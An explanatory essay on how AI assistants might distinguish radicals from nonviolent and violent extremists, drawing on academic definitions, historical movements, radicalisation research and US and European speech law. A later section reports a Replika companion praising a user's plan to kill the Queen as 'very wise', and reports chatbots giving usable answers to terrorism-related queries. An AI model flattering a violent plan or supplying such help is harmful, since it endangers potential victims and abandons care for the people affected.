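# Where AI Assistants Should Draw the Line Between Radical Politics and Extremism

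## What separates a radical from an extremist

An AI assistant is a general-purpose program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers people in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them. People also bring it their politics, including speeches to polish, arguments to try out and grievances. The company that trains or runs an assistant (its provider) has to decide in advance which of these requests the assistant should meet, mainly through two kinds of document. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a published account of how the model should behave. A usage policy sets rules for what customers may use the product for, and the provider enforces it with warnings and account bans. The word "extremism" has no settled meaning, which is a problem for anyone who wants to address it in either document.

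A communist might ask an AI assistant for help defending the abolition of private property in a student debate. Another user, who is campaigning for a referendum to end equal citizenship for a religious minority, might ask for a leaflet. A third might bring up a recent attack on a government office and say it was justified.

People commonly call all three "radicals", but they differ in what they want and in the methods they accept. The communist wants to change nearly everything but may be content to lose the debate and try again next year. The referendum campaigner wants to use an ordinary democratic procedure to deprive some citizens of equal status. The user who defended the attack may hold conventional opinions but thinks it is acceptable to kill for them.

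The history of the word "radical" makes matters worse, because its meaning has nearly reversed. *Radical Attitudes* (Arzheimer, 2011) traces it to British reformers of the late eighteenth century, who wanted to abolish the slave trade, reform the electoral laws and protect citizens' rights. They became known as radicals after the politician Charles James Fox called for "radical reform" in 1797. Between the two world wars, people began to apply the word to communists and fascists, who wanted to overthrow liberal democracy. Parties that still call themselves radical, in Denmark, France, Argentina and elsewhere, are mostly liberal or social-democratic, yet the University of Oslo gives the usual research definition of right-wing radicalism as "illiberal opposition to equality".

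### What scholars make decisive

*Radikalismus und Extremismus* (Bötticher, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Leiden, is the most thorough attempt to distinguish the two terms. It traces the history of both, collects definitions, most of them German, from schoolbooks, reference works, security agencies and several academic disciplines, and derives a "consensus definition" of each.

Bötticher distinguishes radicals from extremists by whether they accept pluralism, meaning that people with other views and ways of life will go on existing and competing. By this definition, a plan for a society that permits only one way of life is not radical. Radicals try to convince their opponents, and when their movement is weak they can withdraw into a niche and accept being irrelevant. Extremists want to subdue their opponents and end open competition between ideas. They also tend to reserve morality for their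 own side, while radicals lean towards a morality that applies to everyone. Radicals need not be pleasant or democratic among themselves, and many radical groups impose rigid discipline and expel dissenters, so the distinction depends on how they would treat everyone else.

Radicals have extreme aims but do not pursue them by extreme means. In Bötticher's definitions, radicals neither reject nor glorify violence, and any violence they use is brief and limited, often directed at property. Extremists glorify violence and use it systematically, up to mass murder.

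The referendum campaigner fits neither definition. Someone who rejects pluralism, as the campaigner does, is not a radical by Bötticher's definition. But the consensus definition of extremism includes systematic acts of violence, and the campaigner plans none.

In *Slicing the Gordian Knot of Political Extremism*, Dono, Alzate and Sabucedo (2024) reviewed the psychological literature and found that researchers use "extremism" in two conflicting senses. Some use it to mean strong conviction, or a place at either end of the left-right scale (extremism as doctrine). Others use it to mean a willingness to force one's ideas on people who disagree (extremism as imposition). They argue that treating these as one thing because both are intense is like equating tennis with baseball because both involve hitting a ball. They would reserve "extremist" for people willing to impose their ideas and revive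 an older word, "ideologue", for people with unbending doctrines. They define a radical as someone who wants profound change in something their society widely accepts.

These labels can overlap. Dono and colleagues point out that someone can seek to impose a single measure, such as a ban on abortion, without wanting to remake society or having much of an ideology. Feminists, civil rights campaigners and several environmental movements wanted radical change and pursued it peacefully.

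So far this fits the three users well. The communist is a radical, and the other two are extremists, whether or not they are also radicals. The problem is how to define violence. Dono and colleagues adopt the World Health Organization's broad definition, in which the use of power that causes psychological harm or deprivation can count as violence, and conclude that extremism is always a violent position. They have a point, since losing one's citizenship is a grave injury even when a majority votes for it. But their account of extremist action also includes insults and deliberate falsehoods. Used that broadly, "violence" no longer distinguishes someone who would vote for a cause from someone who would shoot people for it. An assistant needs that distinction more than most people do, because it has to decide what to help with.

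Alex Schmid, a terrorism researcher in The Hague, argues in *Violent and Non-Violent Extremism* (2014) that the distinction between the two is not valid. Writing mainly about Islamist movements, he separates principled nonviolence in the tradition of Gandhi from militancy that is "not (yet) violent". A group that wants to abolish other people's freedom and has so far hurt nobody may be waiting until it is strong enough. Some evidence supports him. European Eye on Radicalization, reviewing a handbook on the subject, reported that this kind of tactical restraint is more common in religious and far-right extremism. But his argument concerns what a movement will do later, and an assistant usually has only one person and a few paragraphs of text to go on.

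In *Extremism* (2018), J. M. Berger, an American researcher of extremist movements, defined extremism as the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action ranges from verbal abuse to discrimination to genocide. The hostility has to be part of how the group defines success, so a passing quarrel does not qualify.

Berger's definition has two advantages. It does not refer to the mainstream, so it can apply to majorities and governments as well as fringe groups. It also counts the referendum campaigner as an extremist without treating a leaflet as violence. But it may miss the user who defended the attack, because that user might believe only that one official deserved it and have no theory about hostile groups. A communist who thinks workers can flourish only through permanent hostility to former owners, as people, would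 meet the definition, but wanting to change who owns the factories is not enough.

### The German distinction

Germany has had to put this argument into administrative practice. A political dictionary that Bötticher reprints dates the current constitutional usage to 1975. In that usage, radicalism means pursuing radical aims within the constitution, and extremism means acting against the "free democratic basic order". This order is the core of the constitution, which the Federal Constitutional Court has reduced to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. People may oppose anything outside that core. The domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, gives the example of critics of capitalism, who are not extremists merely because they want to change the economic order fundamentally.

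Arguing for communism is legitimate in Germany, but a communist party may not be. Niesen's *Anti-Extremism, Negative Republicanism, Civic Society* describes how West Germany set out to protect its democracy against takeover from the extreme left and the extreme right, and in the 1950s banned one Communist and one neo-Nazi party. Allowing the argument is compatible with banning the party, because a person can argue for common ownership and still expect to face an opposition at the next election. The court found that the Communist Party wanted a dictatorship of the proletariat, which would have left no such opposition.

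The distinction has a long history but is not well settled. Bötticher concluded in *Radikalismus und Extremismus* that Germany still lacked a generally accepted legal definition of extremism. One tradition of German social research nearly reverses the two terms, using "radicalism" for the rejection of democratic procedure, up to the approval of violence, and "extremism" for a position far out on the left-right scale. Readers who move between these literatures have to check how each author uses the terms.

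### Four questions under one word

Much of the disagreement comes from running together four questions:

1. How far do the person's aims lie from what most people around them accept?
2. Does the person accept that others have equal rights, including the right to disagree and organise?
3. What means does the person endorse?
4. What is the person actually doing?

Distance from the mainstream is the poorest guide to telling a radical from an extremist, though it is what most people notice. Schmid argued in an earlier paper that one can properly assess radicalism and extremism only against the mainstream political thought of a given period. That is true of distance, which deserves little weight because the mainstream changes. Arzheimer notes that minority rights, environmentalism and sit-ins all counted as radical in the 1960s and are now well within the mainstream.

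A moderate position does not guarantee tolerance either. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1960 that people anywhere on the left-right scale, including the centre, can wish to suppress dissent. The German political scientists Uwe Backes and Eckhard Jesse disagree, arguing that positions at either end have implications incompatible with liberal democracy, since communists sacrifice liberty for equality and the radical right sacrifices equality for something else. If they were right, an assistant could use distance from the centre as a rough measure of hostility to democracy. But Arzheimer considers the empirical evidence for their claim sparse.

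Acceptance of equal rights is a better guide, though it does not divide people neatly. In a survey published by the political scientist Herbert McClosky in 1964 and recounted by Arzheimer, 90 per cent of the Americans questioned believed in free speech for all, whatever their views. Half of the sample also agreed that books with "wrong political views" did not deserve publication, and a quarter would have suspended due process for dangerous enemies such as communists. Like these respondents, most people who say something illiberal are inconsistent rather than opposed to equal rights. Arzheimer adds that no attitude scale has a natural cut-off between democrats and radicals.

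Drawing this distinction also requires care about which rights are at stake. A communist would abolish a property right that many constitutions protect, but would abolish it for everyone. If the plan also took the vote from former owners or outlawed rival parties, it would no longer treat people as equals. Likewise, if a user wants a state founded on religious law, the question is whether unbelievers would keep their citizenship, worship and freedom to campaign for change. A secessionist wants to redraw a border, which need not take rights from anyone.

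The means people use are a separate question from their aims, and illegal means are not always violent. People who block a road or refuse to pay a tax break the law without hurting anyone. Holding extremist views is also different from acting on them. Dono and colleagues cite research suggesting that people adopt extremist views and carry out extremist violence for different sets of reasons. The term radicalisation therefore needs to be split into radicalisation of opinion, the process of coming to hold extremist views, and radicalisation of action, the process of coming to act violently on them. Dono and colleagues find the word awkward because it refers to becoming an extremist rather than a radical, but they think it is too entrenched to replace.

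Here is how the three users come out, going only on what they have told the assistant:

| User | Distance from the mainstream | Equal rights of others | Means endorsed | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communist in a debate | Large in most countries | No sign of rejecting them | Persuasion | Preparing a speech |
| Referendum campaigner | Depends on the country | Rejects them | A vote | Campaigning |
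| User who defended the attack | Unknown | Unknown | Violence | Stating an opinion |

### Three categories, and who would dispute them

The answers on rights and means define three categories. A radical wants fundamental political or social change but accepts that others have equal rights and may disagree. A nonviolent extremist rejects equal rights or political pluralism but does not advocate or use violence. A violent extremist advocates, supports or uses violence for a political, religious or ideological cause. Violence here means physical force that injures or endangers people, including arson and bombing, but not insults, lies or bad laws.

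By these definitions, the communist is a radical and the referendum campaigner is a nonviolent extremist. The user who defended the attack has taken a violent extremist position, at least in that sentence. But one remark is weak evidence about a person, because people say such things in anger or to see how the assistant will respond.

Bötticher would object that the first category is too strict. Under the consensus definition, radicals may use limited force, and Bötticher does not rule out violent revolution among them. Bötticher could therefore class a revolutionary who favours armed uprising as a radical, but under the categories used here that person is a violent extremist. The stricter line suits an assistant better because helping with an uprising means helping to hurt people, however restrained the plan. The word "revolution" alone does not show that someone favours violence, since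 many people use it to mean a general strike or a landslide election victory.

Critics object to the category of nonviolent extremist on two grounds. Schmid denies that such a person exists in any stable form, as do Dono and colleagues. Others have called the term inherently discriminatory and a way of policing thought, according to TRENDS's *Understanding the violent and non-violent extremism grey zone* (2019). But real movements fit the category. Among the definitions that Bötticher reprints is a 2007 account by the Dutch intelligence service of the "radical dawa", a current of Islamic missionary activity. Its preachers rejected the democratic legal order, urged far-reaching intolerance of everyone who did not share their views and called for anti-democratic action. By the service's account, they did all this without using, glorifying or supporting violence. The service called them "radical",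 which again shows how little that word conveys on its own. Calling such preachers nonviolent extremists describes what they advocate now, without predicting that they will stay peaceful or settling whether anyone should restrict them.

The third category is too broad. It includes both a bomber and someone who approves of the bombing but takes no part in it, and only the question about conduct separates them. Read literally, it would even include a citizen who supports her country's army in a war of self-defence, and hardly anybody uses "extremist" that way.

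### Suffragettes, abolitionists and the ANC

Three movements that most people now admire make a hard test, because opponents called all of them fanatics, extremists or terrorists.

In 1900 no woman could vote in British parliamentary elections. The suffragists around Millicent Fawcett petitioned and marched for the vote, and were radicals in every sense given so far. The suffragettes of the Women's Social and Political Union, which Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughters founded in 1903, had the same aim but lost patience. They smashed windows, then set fire to buildings and planted bombs. In 1913 one bomb wrecked part of an unfinished house meant for David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. Bötticher names the suffragettes among the historical radicals, as campaigners who for the most part used little violence. That description fits their early years better than their later ones.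 If arson and bombing count as violence, the last phase of the campaign was violent extremism in the cause of equal rights. This conclusion is uncomfortable, but it follows from judging means separately from aims, and avoiding it would require classifying a bombing differently when the cause is good.

The American abolitionists split in a similar way. William Lloyd Garrison was a radical who demanded immediate emancipation, wanted the free states to leave the Union and burned a copy of the Constitution in public in 1854, but he rejected violence on principle. John Brown was a violent extremist. He led a party that killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas in 1856, and three years later he raided the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry to start a slave uprising.

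A slaveholding senator in Garrison's time held views that were lawful and, in his own state, mainstream, yet he denied other people all their rights and depended on force for his way of life. Measuring extremism by distance from the mainstream would have identified Garrison, the abolitionist, as the extremist and missed the senator. Loyalty to the constitution would also have failed as a test, because that constitution protected slavery. The German distinction therefore works only where the basic order guarantees equal rights. ECPR, the European association of political scientists, has published a related criticism that most definitions treat extremists as non-state actors and give little attention to how states can be extremist. The categories of rights and means apply to governments without adjustment.

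The African National Congress (ANC) had radical aims and eventually used violence to pursue them. After its founding in 1912, it relied on petitions, and later on strikes and civil disobedience. The Freedom Charter, which it adopted with its allies in the 1950s, declared that South Africa belonged to all who lived in it, black and white. This statement of equal rights was radical under apartheid. The government banned the ANC in 1960, and the next year Nelson Mandela and others set up an armed wing. It began with sabotage, and some of its later attacks killed civilians. In 1987, Margaret Thatcher still called the ANC a typical terrorist organisation.

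On a strict reading of the definitions, the ANC moved from radicalism to violent extremism in 1961, and the government it fought had been violently extremist all along. Many readers will object to using one term for both, and they have some support. Schmid (2013) points out that international humanitarian law accepts certain forms of violent resistance to oppression that national laws forbid. The categories don't settle whether a given act of violence can be justified, so an assistant can still discuss that question. A student who asks whether Mandela was an extremist needs to hear what the ANC wanted, what the state did to it and what its armed wing did after 1961, which will teach the student much more than the label.

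## How often radical views lead to violence, and what chatbots add

Someone who asks an assistant to help draft a manifesto for a state with one permitted religion is a nonviolent extremist, as long as the manifesto rules out force. How the assistant should treat that person depends partly on how many such people later hurt anyone. If many do, there is a case for treating them as people at risk. If hardly any do, they are citizens with illiberal opinions, and an assistant that probes them for warning signs will offend many people to reach the few who might turn violent.

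### Conveyor belt or firewall

Researchers have argued for two decades, mostly about Islamist movements, over whether peaceful extremist groups lead people to violence or keep them from it. One view is that extremist ideas work as a conveyor belt, so a person who absorbs them from a peaceful group is already on the way to a violent one. The image goes back to a 2005 article by the policy analyst Zeyno Baran. The rival view is that peaceful extremist groups act as a firewall, because they give angry people a cause and something nonviolent to do.

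The case for the conveyor belt theory starts from doubts about how committed nonviolent extremist movements are to nonviolence. Schmid, who regards much of this nonviolence as "not (yet) violent", drew up twenty indicators of extremism for monitoring and challenging what such movements say as well as what they do. El-Badawy reviewed the literature on Islamists in *Evidence for the relationship between extremist 'non-violent' ideas and violent radicalisation* and found few cases of nonviolence on principle. More often, groups had adopted nonviolence as a strategy, which they could drop.

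The Tony Blair Institute's research on violent and nonviolent Islamist extremism compared Islamist writings with those of Salafi-jihadis, who fight for a strict Islamic order. Six of the ten most quoted Quranic verses were the same in both, and the concepts overlapped by 70 per cent. This shows that the ideas are close, but it doesn't show that readers move from one literature to the other.

Two New York police analysts, Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, tried to trace how people become terrorists by studying eleven jihadist plots. They described four stages, from an unremarkable life through religious seeking and indoctrination to planning an attack, as the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) recount in *Understanding Political Radicalization*. Because they started from plots and worked backwards, their sample left out people who stopped at religious seeking. *Non-Involvement in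 Terrorist Violence* (Schuurman, 2020) identifies this as a general weakness of the field. For every person who committed violence for al-Qaeda, the IRA or the National Socialist Underground (a German neo-Nazi cell), Schuurman writes, "hundreds if not thousands" of others with similar views and friends did not.

Supporters of the firewall account cite people who held radical views but took no part in violence. *Radicalization's Core* describes British Muslims whose radicalism led them to resist terrorism, and criticises counterterrorism measures that treat an unusual identity as a readiness to kill.

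Stronger evidence comes from *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023), a Leiden University study that compared 103 European and North American extremists who took part in terrorist violence with 103 who did not. The clearest risk factors were access to weapons and alignment with a group or movement that relied only on violence. Extremists were less likely to take part if their group also considered other means, if they were raising children or if they had good self-control. *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, lists fundraising, recruitment and local elections among those other means, and adds that many extremists are unwilling to take personal risks.

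These findings do not refute the conveyor belt theory, because Schuurman and Carthy compared extremists only with other extremists. Someone who joins a party that wants a theocracy may be less likely to attack anyone than someone who joins an armed cell, but more likely than someone who never joined any group. Both accounts could therefore be right. To measure the two effects together, researchers would have to follow many people from before they first encountered extremist ideas, and hardly anyone has done this.

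*The Edge of Violence* (2010), by Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King of the British think tank Demos, comes closer to the comparison an assistant needs. It compares 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims from the same five Western countries who had committed no violence. Each of the 28 wanted a caliphate or Islamic law, or supported Muslims fighting Western forces in Iraq. The paper calls them radicals, though by this report's definitions some would be nonviolent extremists, and those who backed the fighting in Iraq might count as violent extremists.

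Both the terrorists and the nonviolent radicals distrusted the government, hated its foreign policy and felt somewhat excluded from society. The terrorists also loathed Western society, and their understanding of Islam was simpler and shallower. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have joined protests, studied at university and held jobs. Those who turned to violence had often spent time with people who admired it and gave status to anyone prepared to use it.

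*The edge of violence* has a small sample. It also draws on court records and news reports for the terrorists but on in-depth interviews with 20 of the 28 others, which may account for some of the difference in religious understanding. Radicalisation Research's summary of the paper adds that individuals can cross the boundary in either direction. Even so, the terrorists had done less political protest than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if protest were a step towards terrorism.

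### Two pyramids

McCauley and Moskalenko replaced the single path with two separate scales, one for opinion and one for action. They draw each as a pyramid because each higher level has fewer people.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Feels a personal duty to take up violence | Attacks civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
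| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels, going up or down, and a high place on one pyramid does not imply a high place on the other. (McCauley and Moskalenko call the third level of action "radicals", a much narrower use of the word than the one here.)

McCauley and Moskalenko separate radical opinion from radical action because they estimate that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, while those who have acted number perhaps in the hundreds. The estimate is rough, and it concerns people who already approve of violence. The share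 who attack someone is presumably lower still among nonviolent extremists, who do not approve of it.

Beliefs can still matter when only a low share of the people who hold them become violent. If nearly all attackers came from the 5 per cent who approve of suicide bombing, holding that view would raise a person's risk many times over, but only to about one in a hundred. Anyone who treated the opinion as a sign of a coming attack would nearly always be wrong. One article summarises this in its title, *Why beliefs always matter, but rarely help us predict jihadist violence*.

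People also join in violence for reasons other than belief. McCauley and Moskalenko list people who did so out of love for a friend, for revenge or for status, and the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman found that some took up the ideology only after friends or relatives had brought them into a militant group. Opportunity also matters. Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself and others at a CIA base in Afghanistan, had spent months writing jihadist tirades online but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

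Lone attackers are harder to fit into the model, and they matter particularly to an assistant because it usually talks to one person at a time. Some resemble school attackers: isolated, often depressed and nursing a grievance. Others are socially connected and feel unusually strong sympathy for victims. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that people like him challenge the separation of opinion from action, because their strong opinions do seem to produce their actions.

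*Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009) used a questionnaire to test whether activism itself leads to violence. The Activism Intention Scale measured how ready people were to take legal, nonviolent action for their group, and the Radicalism Intention Scale measured how ready they were to take illegal or violent action. Among American and Ukrainian students and in a representative American panel, the two sets of answers were correlated but distinct. The results gave only mixed support to the idea that activism leads easily to radicalism, or that most radicals start as activists. The second scale covers illegal as well as violent acts, so it does not isolate the step to violence, which matters most here.

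### What goes together with violence

The fullest collection of numbers comes from a meta-analysis, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), which pools the results of 127 studies containing 206 samples from 20 mostly Western countries. It separates approval of political violence, willingness to take part in it and actual violent behaviour. For each factor it gives an average correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. It classes values below .10 as very small, .10 to .30 as small, .30 to .50 as moderate and anything higher as large.

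| Factor | Approval of violence | Willingness | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | −.07 | −.03 | −.04 |
| Unemployment | .05 | .06 | .19 |
| Belief that one's own group is superior | .34 | .37 | not pooled |
| Delinquent or radical friends | .17 | not pooled | .30 |
| Criminal history | .29 | not pooled | .35 |
| Approval of violence | — | .48 | .30 |

Approving of violence correlates with committing it at .30, which gives the conveyor-belt account some support. But that accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and a criminal record is at least as closely related to it. The largest correlation with behaviour, .63, was for previous imprisonment, though it rests on only two results. Education and religiosity, which many popular explanations cite, hardly matter. Activism appears more closely linked to violence here than in the Bartlett study, since willingness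 to engage in legal activism correlated at .44 with willingness to use violence. People who care intensely about a cause may simply score high on both.

These figures apply only partly to nonviolent extremists, because most of the studies defined "radical attitudes" as supporting or justifying violence. Someone who wants to end equal citizenship by referendum would not count. The closest measures are belief in the superiority of one's own group, shown in the table, and antidemocratic attitudes, which correlated with approval of violence at only .19. The evidence on behaviour is also thin. Only 12 studies examined known terrorists, and 7 of those compared them with nonviolent radicals. Nearly all the samples were taken at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the opinion or the violence came first. Wolfowicz and colleagues say that fewer than 1 per cent of people with radical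 beliefs ever act on them, but they cite McCauley and Moskalenko for this, so it is not a separate estimate.

Several of the factors overlap, and a later study tried to separate them. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested together the twelve strongest correlates of willingness to use violence, in a sample of 10,407 people from 40 countries. The strongest factors in this combined test were finding moral excuses for violence, being so absorbed in a cause that one cannot disengage from it, and feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. Once these were taken into account, knowing which ideological group a person supported added little to predicting their willingness to use violence.

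That result suggests that an assistant should pay more attention to how people talk about violence than to which cause they hold. But Bélanger and colleagues recruited mainly supporters of governing parties and followers of majority religions, so they compared mainstream causes with one another and can't say whether fringe ideologies are more dangerous.

Cottee's *Radicalisation Discourse*, a report for the British government's Commission for Countering Extremism, gives reason to question this literature. It examined the 50 most cited articles on radicalisation and deradicalisation and found that only 13 rested wholly or substantially on new data. Only one of the 10 most cited did. Cottee also found little evidence for the official idea of a "vulnerable person" who is passively manipulated by shadowy recruiters. However, the most cited articles are not necessarily the best or the newest.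 Half of the studies in the 2021 meta-analysis had appeared since 2018, too late to have gathered many citations. Cottee's criticism therefore applies more to the theories that officials repeat than to the recent measurements.

If few radicals are vulnerable people, a user who defends theocracy has probably thought about it and will notice when an assistant responds with concern instead of an argument. Fisher, Abel and McCann (2023) warn in *Differentiating Violent and Non-Violent Extremists* that prevention programmes aimed at people with radical beliefs spread resources thinly and can make matters worse. On this evidence, an assistant should treat radicals and nonviolent extremists as ordinary citizens by default. A user's approval of violence is a reason for more attention, and talk of a personal duty to act or of getting weapons is a much stronger reason.

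### What chatbots add

All of this research is about people influenced by other people. A chatbot could in principle influence someone in the same way, and in one well-documented case a chatbot seems to have helped do so.

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He presented the plan as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, when British troops fired on a crowd in India. He also called himself a "murderous Sikh Sith assassin", after the villains of the *Star Wars* films. Over several weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He regarded Sarai as his partner and as an angel he would rejoin after death. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed,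 and when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this very wise.

In 2023 a judge sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic but found that his homicidal thoughts had come first. Chail had also tried to join the Ministry of Defence police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family. He therefore seems to have formed the intention before he used the AI companion, which encouraged it. That encouragement is an extreme result of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users to please them.

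Such cases appear to be very rare. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, judged Chail's to be the only confirmed case of a chatbot aiding someone's self-radicalisation towards political violence. Allen mentions a similar case before the French courts and warns against complacency. Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has also raised the possibility that terrorists will build chatbots to recruit people. Hall tested a persona on the app Character.ai that posed as an Islamic State commander and tried to recruit him, but the persona's creator seems to have meant it as satire or provocation. Allen considers deliberate recruitment by chatbot technically possible but not yet widespread.

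Attackers have used chatbots for planning far more often. Allen lists cases from 2025 alone that include the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, a mass stabbing at a Finnish school and a foiled plot in Singapore. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It covers operational use and deliberately excludes propaganda. In August 2026, police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI.

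Armed groups use chatbots in an organised way. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that they had used chatbots a lot. ADF Magazine reports her finding that Boko Haram and a rival group have specialised units and internal training for this, and have used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks and fix weapons. These people had joined a war before they used chatbots, and they wanted technical help. Models still give such help too often. In one test that DW reported in July 2026, 32 per cent of terrorism-related queries got usable answers.

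Requests for practical help with an attack are easier to document than a chatbot's influence on someone's beliefs. A request for bomb-making instructions stays in a chat log, where investigators can find it and date it. A gradual change of mind is much harder to trace to a cause. Even in Chail's case, with thousands of messages to read, nobody can be sure that he would have stayed away from Windsor without them. The single confirmed case is therefore a minimum, but more than a billion people now use AI systems, and one case among them gives providers little reason to treat political conversation as dangerous, though it does give them good reason to make sure that their models never praise a plan to kill someone.

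## What free-expression and terrorism law allow

A provider could avoid much of the argument about extremism by letting its assistant help with any lawful speech, but countries disagree about what speech is lawful. The sentence "The state must be overthrown, by force if need be" names no target, date or group, but it endorses force for a political cause, so it is a violent extremist statement by the definitions used here. People can lawfully publish it almost anywhere in the United States, but could go to prison for publishing it in Britain.

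### The United States

The leading American case is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally filmed for television that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction under the First Amendment. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

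Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the speaker wanted the audience to break the law, that the lawbreaking was imminent, and that the audience was likely to act. A speaker who only knew that somebody might break the law does not meet the first requirement. The prosecution failed on imminence in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), where a protester shouted, as police cleared an antiwar demonstration off a street, that the crowd would take the street back later. The Court held that this was at worst a call for lawbreaking at some indefinite time.

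The test sentence would not meet the imminence condition in a pamphlet, an essay or a chat with an assistant. If someone shouted it to an armed crowd facing a thin police line outside a parliament, it could meet all three conditions. The rule applies across the political spectrum. In 1982 the Court relied on *Brandenburg* to protect Charles Evers, a civil rights organiser who had warned a crowd that people who broke a boycott of white-owned shops would have their necks broken.

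The statutes alone are misleading here. The Smith Act of 1940, which Congress has never repealed, makes it a crime to advocate overthrowing the US government by force, as the test sentence does. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders under the Act in 1951, but six years later it narrowed the Act to urging people to act, rather than to believe something. *Brandenburg* now leaves prosecutors little room to use it.

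Threats have a lower threshold than incitement. Billy Counterman sent a singer he had never met hundreds of Facebook messages that frightened her. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the sender was at least reckless, meaning the sender knew people could take the words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Incitement requires intent because it is so close to political dissent that a looser rule would deter people from lawful protest. The test sentence threatens nobody in particular, unlike a message telling a named official to resign or be shot.

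American law is much stricter about working with a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. Federal law forbids knowingly giving such a group "material support", which includes training, expert advice and services as well as money and weapons. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, how to petition the United Nations and use international law to settle disputes peacefully. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress could make this a crime. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's other resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. Helpers break the law if they know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism, even if they do not want any violence. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting,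 would have required proof that they knew or intended that their help would further terrorism.

The ruling covers only help coordinated with the group or given under its direction. An American acting alone may still publish an article praising the PKK. So a user who writes on their own initiative that the state must be overthrown by force commits no crime. But a user who drafts a polite petition to the UN at the request of a designated group may face up to 20 years in prison. An assistant could not distinguish these users by the political content of the text, because the legal difference depends on who asked for it.

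### Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights gave its classic statement of the article's scope in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), holding that it covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or any part of the population. Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex and drugs. He still lost, because the court accepted that Britain could seize the book to protect young people's morals.

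That result follows from Article 10, which lets a government restrict speech if a law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". The judges also give governments some discretion, called the margin of appreciation, and give them more when the restriction is meant to fight terrorism. Governments do not have to show that violence is imminent.

The difference from *Brandenburg* is clear in *Zana v. Turkey* (1997), which the UK Supreme Court reviewed at length in *R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)* (2026). A former mayor of the most important city in south-eastern Turkey told journalists that he supported the PKK's national liberation movement but opposed massacres, and that the PKK killed women and children by mistake. Turkey sentenced him to twelve months in prison. The Strasbourg court found this proportionate because the PKK was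 murdering civilians at the time and support from so prominent a figure could inflame the situation. It considered what his words meant and what they might lead to, without finding that he had meant to incite anyone.

The court also upheld a French cartoonist's conviction in *Leroy v. France* (2008). He had drawn the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a caption celebrating them, and a weekly published the cartoon two days later. The court took into account that the cartoon undermined the victims' dignity, as Dignity & Democracy (2026), a University of Exeter site, notes. American judges would have given that no weight. Under this case law, Article 10 probably protects the test sentence when an obscure essayist writes it in a peaceful country, but probably not when a popular politician says it during an insurgency.

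Some speakers lose the protection of Article 10 altogether. Article 17 denies any right to engage in activity "aimed at the destruction" of the Convention's other rights, and where it applies, the court does not weigh the speaker's interests. In 1957 the body that then screened cases for the court used Article 17 to reject a complaint from the banned German Communist Party, because the party wanted a dictatorship. In *Hizb ut-Tahrir v. Germany* (2012), the court applied it to an organisation that had called for the violent destruction of Israel and the killing of its inhabitants. Whether Article 17 would apply to the test sentence probably depends on what the speaker wants to replace the state with.

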